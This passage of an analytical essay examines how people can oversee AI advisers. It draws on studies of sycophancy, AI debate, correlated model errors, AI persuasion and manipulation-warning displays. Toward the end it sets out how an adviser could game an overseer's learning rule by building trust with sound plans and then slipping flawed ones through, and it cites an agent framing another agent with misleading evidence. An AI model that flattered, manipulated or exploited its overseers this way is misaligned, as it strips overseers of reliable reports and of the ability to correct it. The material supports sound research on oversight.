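The researchers also described 1,591 disputes from both sides, which avoids the weakness of using only posts whose writers were at fault. The ordinary model told both parties they were not to blame in 25% of the disputes, and the strongly sycophantic persona did so in 63%.

An AI that changes its answer when a user states a leaning is not always flattering them. Someone who leans towards a cautious investment has shown something about how much risk they want to take, and a good adviser would use that information. A changed answer is better evidence of flattery on questions where the user's wishes are irrelevant, such as whether a bridge will hold. An overseer can avoid part of the problem by asking without stating a view, much as Han Fei told kings to conceal what they wanted. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the considerations the AI raised depended heavily on which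 way the user leaned in their first message.

Even on factual questions, the test shows only whether the chatbot is following the user, and a chatbot that holds its position may still be wrong. Suppose an overseer submits each of 100 plans twice, once saying they like it and once saying they dislike it. The chatbot's verdict changes with the comment on 60 plans, so the overseer ignores those verdicts. It approves 20 plans both times and rejects 20 both times. If 15 of the 20 approved plans are sound, its approval justifies 75% confidence. If only 10 are sound, it justifies 50%. The overseer would see the same test results in either case.

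## Second opinions from rival advisers and checking systems

An adviser that gives the same answer however the overseer phrases the question may still be wrong, so the overseer could ask another adviser. Han Fei doubted that this would help, because advisers who seem independent may be working together. With AI, the second adviser may also be right but fail to persuade the overseer.

### Rivals of equal strength

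Officials in different departments often disagree about foreign policy. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed turning their quarrels into a balanced debate in front of the executive, such as a president, a system he called multiple advocacy. The executive has to make sure that somebody argues for each serious option and make up for differences in advocates' resources, such as skill, information and access to the person deciding. Someone also has to watch for malfunctions and correct them before they affect the decision. For example, if all the advocates rely on one source of information, the debate may look balanced when it is not.

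Officials who bargain among themselves will not necessarily produce such a debate, so George wanted someone to manage it and bring in outside advocates if necessary. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review of the evidence since 1972, concluded that these practices had helped to uncover avoidable errors. They were hard to evaluate, though, because organisations had applied them unevenly.

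A leader whose advisers all agree can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared this with sincere dissent by measuring the number and quality of solutions people came up with. They tried devil's advocates known to believe what they argued, ones known to disbelieve it, and ones whose real opinion was unknown. Sincere dissenters did better than all three. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

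The difference need not come from better arguments. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on a compensation case in which researchers scripted identical words for the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate. The two conditions therefore differed only in whether participants thought the dissenter was sincere.

An AI system that argues for whichever side it is given is a kind of devil's advocate, so an overseer might think less hard about its objections than about a colleague's. Nemeth and colleagues studied how well people think for themselves, but an overseer also needs to judge which adviser is right. Experiments with AI debaters measure that ability directly.

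### Two debaters and a hidden story

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems could argue opposite sides of a question in front of a less capable judge. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge can rely on each debater to expose the other's false claims.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. In a debate, two copies of an AI model that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. For comparison, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked it questions. Judges could read up to 900 words of argument in either case. Software marked each quotation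 that matched the story exactly, so a debater could not pass off an invented one as genuine.

People who had not read the story were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. The accuracy with a debate was about the same as that of people in earlier research who had read the story. Model judges, who also had not read it, were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with a single adviser and 76% with a debate.

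Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and choosing the most convincing. Model judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, because the extra skill helped wrong answers more than right ones, as with the better persuader in the arithmetic example. In debates, more persuasive advisers made the judges more accurate. The extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more, probably because that debater could find better quotations and point out what the opponent had left out.

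The result depends on those quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge could not tell. An overseer can get similar protection when advisers argue about a contract or computer program that they can quote, but less easily when they disagree about what a new drug will do.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, using only AI judges. The judges were generally more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. But the single adviser was wrong half the time, which made it a weak comparison, so they also had the judges answer alone. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge could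 not see, and giving the judge the article helped more. When everyone had the same information, debate helped a little or not at all.

An ordinary adviser also chooses its own answer and is usually right. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the questions with no hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A single adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge was slightly more likely to reject a right answer but much more likely to catch a wrong one.

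That trade-off does not always benefit the overseer. If 84 of 100 answers are right, an opponent that helps the judge catch half of the wrong ones prevents 8 mistakes. If it also talks the judge out of a tenth of the right answers, it causes about 8 new mistakes. In that case, the overseer gains only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, which is often true of decisions about safety.

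### Debates with human judges since 2025

The models in those experiments are long out of date, and Kenton and colleagues used no human judges. Two later experiments tested people who already held views on the subject.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a randomly chosen side, and judged the claim again. The AI had access to reference sources and cited them.

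Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran an experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. They designed it so that about half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each participant then judged a more specific claim before and after either reading a debate or questioning a single adviser.

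| Experiment | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | 60%, 88% | 60%, 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

For Khan and colleagues, "before" means the accuracy of people who answered without help.

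In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a single adviser argued for the truth, but judges who started with the right answer also switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for a falsehood. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5, so a judge's switching was weak evidence that the adviser was right. Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. For sceptics the difference was 5 points and could be due to chance.

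The improvement in Carro and colleagues' experiment is statistically significant but easy to overrate. The debate group started below 50%, so even random changes of mind would have raised its accuracy. Its final accuracy was 57.6% among roughly 90 people, which is not clearly better than guessing. In groups this small, the final 9-point gap between debate and a single adviser could also be due to chance.

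Judges' confidence was more useful after a debate. When Carro and colleagues combined everyone who had read a debate and judged the same claim, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, judges reached that level of confidence on about two thirds of the questions and got 94% of them right. An overseer could act on the confident judgements and postpone decisions on the rest. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident even after a debate, though less so than after a single adviser.

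Debate has also sometimes failed with human judges. Kenton and colleagues describe early experiments in which people who read one or two rounds of debate between humans did not become significantly more accurate. In another experiment, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges and describes how hard it is to help people who can see the answers of an AI that is usually, but not always, correct.

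Replacing the human judge with an AI model does not reliably solve the problem either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 had more knowledge of the subjects to begin with, and Gemma-3-4B may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

Debate also might not keep working as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but success fell in all four games as the AI grew stronger. Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which AI models trained through debate did so, although they also became more accurate at mathematics.

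### A display that exposed the adviser

A second system could watch the conversation and point out how the adviser is trying to influence the overseer, instead of arguing for the other side. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of this kind with 488 Americans. Each participant asked an AI model for advice, for example about managing money. The model had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions.

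About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw the DISARM display, which interrupted the chat after the third reply to warn that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might work on the reader and what hidden incentive it might serve. A summary counted the tactics and incentives found so far.

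Participants rated their agreement with a harmful belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Agreement rose by 15.3 points with the ordinary window and 3.3 points with the display, a reduction of 78%. The reduction was about half when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, though the advisers and topics were different. The true reduction may be larger than 78%, because participants' first ratings were low and some of the rise was probably drift towards the middle, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

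The display could show the adviser's aim because the researchers had built the adviser to reveal it. Before each reply, the AI wrote a private plan naming the tactic and incentive it would use, if any, and the display took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues call this an "oracle" design. They wanted to know whether accurate warnings help, separately from whether a checker can produce them.

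Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but gave up. An outside checker would have to work this way because, as they point out, it will not have access to the adviser's plan once deployed. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other at between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier agreed with them at between 0.01 and 0.11, so its labels were hardly better than random ones.

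A company that runs its own AI adviser might be able to read the adviser's written reasoning, which would make its situation more like the experiment. But Smith and colleagues instructed their adviser to choose a tactic and write it down. An adviser that acquired a hidden aim in training would have no such instruction, and the aim might not appear in its written reasoning.

Every adviser in the experiment was trying to steer people, as Orchinik and Rand's chatbots were, so the results can't show how much harm false alarms would do. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a checker flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 16 manipulative replies and 98 honest ones, so only 14% of its warnings would be correct. An overseer who believed every warning would reject a lot of good advice, and one who noticed the false alarms might start to ignore the warnings.

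Even accurate warnings did not make most people confront the AI. Participants with the display offered no resistance in 40% of their messages. They disputed the AI's claims in another 28%, but challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, although those who found the advice convincing would naturally have argued less.

### Advisers that make the same mistakes

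An overseer who can't find a reliable checker might ask a second AI system whether it agrees. Its agreement is weaker evidence if the two systems tend to be wrong about the same things.

Suppose two advisers each wrongly endorse 20 of every 100 bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, the second adviser endorses a fifth of the 20 bad plans that the first endorsed, so both endorse 4 of the 100. If their mistakes are correlated, the overlap is larger:

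chance that both endorse a bad plan = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each adviser's chance of endorsing a bad plan and r is the correlation between advisers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. With p at 0.2 and r at 0.6, the chance that both endorse a bad plan is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6%. Out of every 100 bad plans, a second opinion therefore cuts the number that get through from 20 to about 14, whereas it would cut it to 4 if the advisers were independent.

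To judge what joint approval is worth, an overseer also needs to know how often the advisers endorse good plans. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that each adviser endorses 90% of good plans, that the correlation is the same for good and bad plans, and that half of all plans are good.

| Correlation between the advisers | Bad plans both endorse | Good plans both endorse | Chance that a plan both endorse is good |
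|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 81% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 83.7% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 86.4% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 82% |

The last row is the same as having one adviser. At a correlation of 0.6, the second adviser raises the overseer's justified confidence from 82% to 86%. An overseer who assumed the two advisers were independent would be 95% confident.

Language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong, although the researchers knew of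 no public link between them.

The 60% is how often the two models gave the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both got wrong, so it is different from the correlation of 0.6 in the example. An overseer deciding whether to approve a plan needs to know instead how often the second adviser endorses bad plans that the first has endorsed.

Getting a second opinion from another company's model helps only a little. After Kim and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

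Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that accounts for how often accurate models would agree by chance. When compared only with models from other developers, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are now old, so they can't show how similar the mistakes of today's models are. If the trend has continued and an overseer replaces both advisers with better ones, the new advisers will make fewer mistakes, but the overseer will find it harder to catch those that remain.

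Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will count the mistake as a correct answer.

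Adding more copies of the same model does not solve this. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges read a debate and then discuss it, giving some judges true general beliefs about the subject and others false ones. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 26% of the time and incorrect ones 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up correct answers 19% of the time and incorrect ones 26% of the time. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from the different models alone.

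Debate avoids part of the problem, because two debaters assigned to opposite sides can't both endorse a bad plan. But if they are copies of one model, they may share a blind spot. Neither will then mention the decisive flaw, and the debater on the correct side will have only weaker arguments. In Khan and colleagues' debates, which used copies of the same model, the most common cause of human judges' mistakes was weak arguments on the correct side.

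An overseer can measure how much two advisers' errors overlap by testing both on cases with known answers. Suppose each adviser endorses 20 of 100 plans known to be bad. If the second endorses 4 of the first's 20, their errors are close to independent on plans of this kind. If it endorses 14 of them, the correlation is about 0.6.

### A human colleague against an AI adviser

A human colleague may make different mistakes than an AI does, which would make their opinion valuable. But multiple advocacy requires advocates of roughly equal skill, and AI systems have out-persuaded even champion debaters in text conversation. A colleague who rightly objects to an AI adviser's plan may therefore still lose the argument.

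Suppose that when two equally skilled advocates debate, the one who is right wins 70% of the time. An overseer who always sides with the winner will then be right 70% of the time. Now suppose an AI that is right in half of its debates argues against a less persuasive person. The AI wins 90% of the debates in which it is right and 60% of those in which it is wrong. Out of 100 debates, the AI wins 45 in which it is right and 30 in which it is wrong. The person wins the other 25 and is right in 20 of them. The overseer is now right 65% of the time.

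The overseer could do better by accounting for the difference in skill. The AI is right in 45 of the 75 cases it wins (60%), while the person is right in 20 of the 25 cases they win (80%). An objection that survives the AI's best reply therefore deserves more weight than a win for the AI. To work this out, the overseer needs some idea of how much more persuasive the AI is, which most overseers have no way to measure.

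An AI adviser can have advantages over a human colleague besides skill. If it wrote a program, it can answer questions about any part of the code at once, while a colleague might need a day to read it. It may also be available for every decision, while the colleague has other work. George proposed that the executive compensate for such differences. An overseer could give the colleague more time and access to the same files, and limit the AI to short, slow messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The colleague could also use another AI system to look for objections, but that system may overlook the same flaws as the adviser.

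The colleague's opinion is most useful if it is independent. Someone who reads the adviser's case first may be convinced for the same reasons as the overseer, in which case their agreement adds little. Carro and colleagues' human judges were no more accurate after discussing a debate with one another (62% right) than before the discussion (63%). Combining the separate answers of several judges, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. An overseer could similarly ask colleagues to examine a plan and write down their verdicts separately, before any of them reads the AI's argument for it.

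## Advisers that predict the listener's reactions

Colleagues who record their verdicts separately may still read the adviser's case afterwards, and an AI adviser could write a different version for each of them. Whether that would make them easier to persuade depends on how well the adviser can predict their reactions. It might use facts about one person, such as age, politics or personality, or a statistical model of how people in general react, learned from thousands of earlier conversations. Or it might plan several messages ahead, first finding out what a listener knows and wants, then deciding what to tell them.

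### Facts about one person

Personalisation means fitting a message to what is known or inferred about the individual listener. For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for enthusiastic extraverts and one for reserved, quiet people. In their first experiment, 120 people rated which advertisement in each pair was more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire. People tended to prefer the advertisement written for their own level of extraversion, openness or conscientiousness, though not agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people gave the same pattern.

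In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured how much a 200-word message by GPT-4 changed readers' opinions on one of four political issues. Messages tailored to the reader's real characteristics moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for messages tailored to the wrong characteristics and 6.2 for a generic message. The generic message's lead over the correctly tailored ones could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 nine characteristics worked no better than giving it one.

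These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared personalised messages with different things. On support for NATO, a generic message moved opinion by 8.4 points, correctly fitted messages by 5.6 and wrongly fitted ones by 1.0. Comparing only the correctly and wrongly fitted messages would make personalisation look very effective. In their first experiments, Matz and colleagues made this kind of comparison, between an advertisement written for the reader's personality and one written for the opposite personality. They also measured which advertisement people rated as more effective, and someone can prefer an advertisement's style without wanting the phone any more than before.

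Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons why GPT-4 gained nothing from the personal data. The best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what particular groups believe, or treat all members of a group as if they thought alike. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) later agreed that their result does not show that AI personalisation can't work. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

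*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence that personalisation aids persuasion. In the study, 900 people each spent about ten minutes debating either another participant or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two humans where the opponent had no such facts. This means that when GPT-4 with these facts and a human opponent without them were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.81 to 1).

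That figure combines the effect of the personal facts with GPT-4's general skill, since the human opponents in that comparison had no facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts separates the two. The original paper reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues said in *Author Correction* (September 2026) that this was a calculation error. The personal facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the true effect could be anything from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. With only 150 debates of each kind, the experiment was too small to settle whether the facts helped GPT-4. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who did not.

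| Study | Personalised message compared with | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first experiments | A message for the opposite personality | Rated advertisements | Preferred the matching one for three traits of four |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | A generic message | Gave their opinion on a policy | No detectable advantage |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without personal facts | Gave their opinion after a debate | Higher odds, but could be chance |

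Scepticism seems to give little protection against whatever advantage personalisation has. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies with 1,767 participants in total. They used real political advertisements from Facebook, and a language model estimated how much each would appeal to people open to new experiences. Each participant saw five advertisements that did not match their personality and ten that did. Before five of the matching ones, a pop-up warned that the advertisement seemed to have a style designed to appeal to them. People rated the matching advertisements as more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. Each study had at least about a 95% chance of detecting even a 5% reduction. Matz and colleagues also found no detectable change when they told people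 that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities.

Like flattery, a style that suits the reader gives a warned person no opposing argument to answer. This may be why these warnings did less than Orchinik and Rand's. But Carrella and colleagues measured ratings, so their result does not show whether the matching advertisements changed anyone's mind.

### What works on people in general

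The 2025 study of 76,977 people by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to measure even a small benefit from personal data. Participants discussed one of 707 political positions with an AI model. The model received some participants' initial ratings and written explanations of their views. In the later experiments it also received details such as their age, education, party and trust in AI.

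The table shows how much this and other changes added to the shift in opinion. Fine-tuning here means further training on unusually persuasive earlier conversations. Open models are ones that anybody can download and retrain.

| Change | Added shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |
| Instructions to rely on information, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
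| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

Personal data made the models only about 5% more persuasive. Without it, they moved people by about 8.5 points. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but OpenAI had trained them differently after they learned from general text. This difference in training had about eight times the effect of personal data.

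Even the models without personal data could learn about their listeners, because people reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so the experiment measured only what a model gains from having the facts at the start. Some models also had instructions to find out the listener's moral values and argue in terms of them, or to draw out the listener's views before offering any evidence. Both strategies worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so questions may have left less time for arguments, or the models may have used the answers badly.

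Models sometimes became considerably less accurate as they became more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 12.5 percentage points less often than the older one. When instructed to rely on information, it made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personal data would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of their claims would be inaccurate. Across all the combinations tested, the average shift was 9.4 points, and an average of 16% of claims were inaccurate.

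The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the number of claims is what persuades people, and a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes. If so, an overseer who catches a few false claims will reduce the adviser's influence only a little.

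### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model scored replies by how far each was likely to move a listener, rather than by how much raters would approve of it. They built it by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, with people's opinions measured before and after each one. They cut each conversation off at different points, and the model learned to predict from the text before the cut how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the listener's next message, whether the listener would give the latest reply a "thumbs up", and how much the listener would enjoy the conversation and feel they had learned.

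During a new conversation, the persuading AI wrote 12 possible replies to each message, and the listener saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. The persuading AI did not have to understand the listener, because the reward model predicted how people would react. The reward model's training included no measure of whether the claims were true.

The benefit depends on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose the replies' true effects follow a bell curve. With 12 replies, the highest score is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that lead is luck, because the score is only a prediction. If the correlation between predicted and true effects is *r*, then

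expected gain = 1.63 × *r* × standard deviation of the true effects

If the standard deviation is 2 points and *r* is 0.3, choosing the best of 12 replies gains about 1 point over sending one at random. Raising *r* to 0.6 doubles the gain to about 2 points. Writing 20 replies raises the formula's multiplier only from 1.63 to 1.87, so better predictions increase the gain much more than extra drafts do. Hackenburg and colleagues used 20 replies in their last experiment, which tested commercial models, and the gain was still under a point. They suggest that these models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much, which corresponds to a small standard deviation in the formula.

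Even so, the reward model raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9. That made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without permission from a large AI company.

Selection is a particular problem for sceptical overseers because it favours replies that get past their scepticism. Suppose an overseer would accept 90% of the reports an adviser might write for a good plan and 20% of those it might write for a bad one. If the adviser sends one of its possible reports at random, acceptance is evidence that the plan is good, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5. With equal numbers of good and bad plans, 82% of accepted plans are good.

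Now suppose the adviser writes 12 reports for each plan and can predict perfectly which ones the overseer will accept. If the overseer's reactions to the 12 are independent, the chance that all 12 reports for a bad plan would fail is 0.8^12, or about 7%, so the adviser can get 93% of bad plans accepted and almost all of the good ones. The ratio of the acceptance rate for good plans to that for bad plans falls to about 1.07, and only 52% of accepted plans are good. A stricter overseer who would accept just 5% of the reports for bad plans does better, but 46% of bad plans still have at least one report that the overseer would accept.

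No real adviser predicts perfectly, and an adviser with useless predictions would do no better than chance. The reports for one plan would share many weaknesses, so the overseer's reactions to them would not be independent. If every honest description of a plan reveals the same fatal flaw, writing more descriptions does not help the adviser. The overseer can also test the plan itself. If the plan is a program, for example, running it on the overseer's own cases gives the same result whichever report came with it.

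### Planning what to reveal

The reward model in these experiments scored one reply at a time. A skilled human persuader may also ask questions early to prepare for a later argument. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used a game called MindGames to test whether language models can do this. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what people do in terms of what they believe and want.

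The persuader in MindGames tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals, for instance on AI policy. The proposals have different effects on three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener isn't told four of them. The persuader may leave facts out but can't state false ones.

Suppose the listener wants slower development and more public trust, and starts out preferring proposal C. The persuader wants the listener to choose A. If the persuader reveals that A would slow development and C would speed it up, the listener switches to A. But B would both slow development and raise public trust, so a listener with all the facts would choose B. To win, the persuader has to reveal those first two facts and say nothing about B.

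The listener was a simple program that always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. It answered questions about its information and preferences but volunteered nothing. Persuaders could see these from the start in some games and had to ask for them in others. The 124 human persuaders won 22% of games when they could see them and 29% when they had to ask. OpenAI's o1-preview model won 78% when it could see them, but did not do reliably better than chance when it had to ask.

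*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a later model, o3. It won 65% of games when it could see the listener's information and 6% when it had to ask, compared with about 7.5% for a persuader who reveals facts at random.

The AI models lost mainly because they asked too few questions. In the first study, human persuaders asked about everything the listener knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for the humans. When Moore and colleagues made it choose at every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 16 of 20 games. It could evidently use the answers, but it rarely asked for them unless prompted.

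In their 2026 experiments, Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with human listeners. In one, listeners had assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal. When the persuaders had to ask for information, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%. o3 also beat human persuaders in another experiment, where listeners acted on their own values. Its lead was statistically significant only in games where the persuaders could see the listener's information. The samples were also small, partly because Moore and colleagues left out 182 of 413 games because the listener's first choice did not fit the assigned values.

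The contrast suggests that o3 could persuade people without working out what they knew and wanted. Human listeners may respond to confident or fluent arguments, and may volunteer information that the program did not. An adviser's poor score on a test of planning should therefore not reassure an overseer. Overseers also write specifications, comments and objections, which give an adviser much of the information that the models in MindGames failed to ask for. When given that information, both models did far better than humans at choosing which facts to reveal. Both are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models are much better at long, multi-step tasks.

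An adviser that can act as well as talk has more ways to influence an overseer. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test of whether AI models can plan actions that lead others to believe something, without trying to persuade them in conversation. Its introduction gives the example of an AI agent that frames another agent for its own misconduct by making misleading evidence easy to find and suppressing the rest. A second opinion would not help an overseer if both advisers relied on the same misleading evidence.

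### Exploiting an overseer who learns from experience

An adviser may not need to predict every reaction if it knows the rule by which the overseer decides whom to trust. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which two players play the same game many times. One player learns from past results, and the other knows how the first one learns.

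Suppose an AI adviser submits one plan a day, and the overseer either approves it at once or audits it first. An audit wastes a day if the plan is sound, but saves a day overall if the plan is flawed, because the overseer avoids repairing the damage. The overseer always finds out afterwards whether the plan was sound, and keeps a running total of the net days that auditing every plan so far would have saved. When the total is above zero, the overseer audits the next plan.

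An adviser can get flawed plans approved by first submitting 50 sound ones, which bring the total to −50. If it then submits 50 flawed plans, the total only rises back to zero, and the overseer approves all 100 plans without auditing any of them.

The overseer's rule is defensible. Auditing all 100 plans would have wasted 50 days and saved 50, so it would have been no better than auditing none. In game theory, a player has no regret if, over many games, no single option used every time would have done noticeably better than the player's actual choices. The overseer has no regret in this sense, even though the adviser fully achieved its objective.

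Changing the rule does not help much. If the overseer looks only at the last ten plans, the adviser can alternate sound and flawed ones. If the overseer is more sceptical at first and starts the total at 20, they will audit the first 20 plans. The adviser can submit 20 sound plans and then continue as before, so the added scepticism only delays the first flawed plan.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved a general version of this result. They showed that a player who knows the other's rule can do about as well against any no-regret learner as it would if it had to announce its strategy in advance and the learner then chose the best response. If the adviser had to announce how often its plans would be flawed, it would say slightly less than half, because auditing would then waste slightly more time than it saved, so the overseer would not audit. The adviser can get about the same result by simply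 following that strategy unannounced, because the overseer learns from experience that auditing is not worth the time.

They also showed that in some games with more than two options, the adviser can do even better against common learning rules that favour whatever has worked best on average so far. To rule out this extra gain, the learner has to pass a stricter test, which is that replacing any one option with another every time they chose it would not have given a better result. In the example, even an overseer who passes that test can't stop the adviser from submitting flawed plans almost half the time and getting nearly all of them approved.

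The theorem describes an adviser that aims to get flawed plans approved and has an exact model of how the overseer learns. Its share of flawed plans also depends on the stakes. If auditing a flawed plan saved nine days instead of one, auditing would be worthwhile once more than a tenth of the plans were flawed, so the adviser would have to keep the share below a tenth. But a running total that treats all plans alike would still let the adviser reserve its flawed plans for the most important decisions.

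Even an adviser that predicts an overseer's psychology well can't predict which plans will be audited if the overseer picks them by rolling dice, whatever the adviser's record. If the overseer audits one plan in five, on average four flawed plans get through for every one caught. The adviser then gains from submitting flawed plans only if the loss from being caught is less than four times the gain from each success. The audit must be able to find the flaw without relying on the adviser's explanation.

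### An adviser with months of messages

In experiments so far, personal data has added little to AI's persuasiveness, with a gain of less than half a point in the largest experiment. This evidence falls well short of showing that an AI adviser can already manipulate people by knowing them intimately. But the models in these studies had only a few facts and perhaps a paragraph about a stranger, whereas an AI adviser at work might have thousands of an overseer's messages and a record of every decision the overseer has made.

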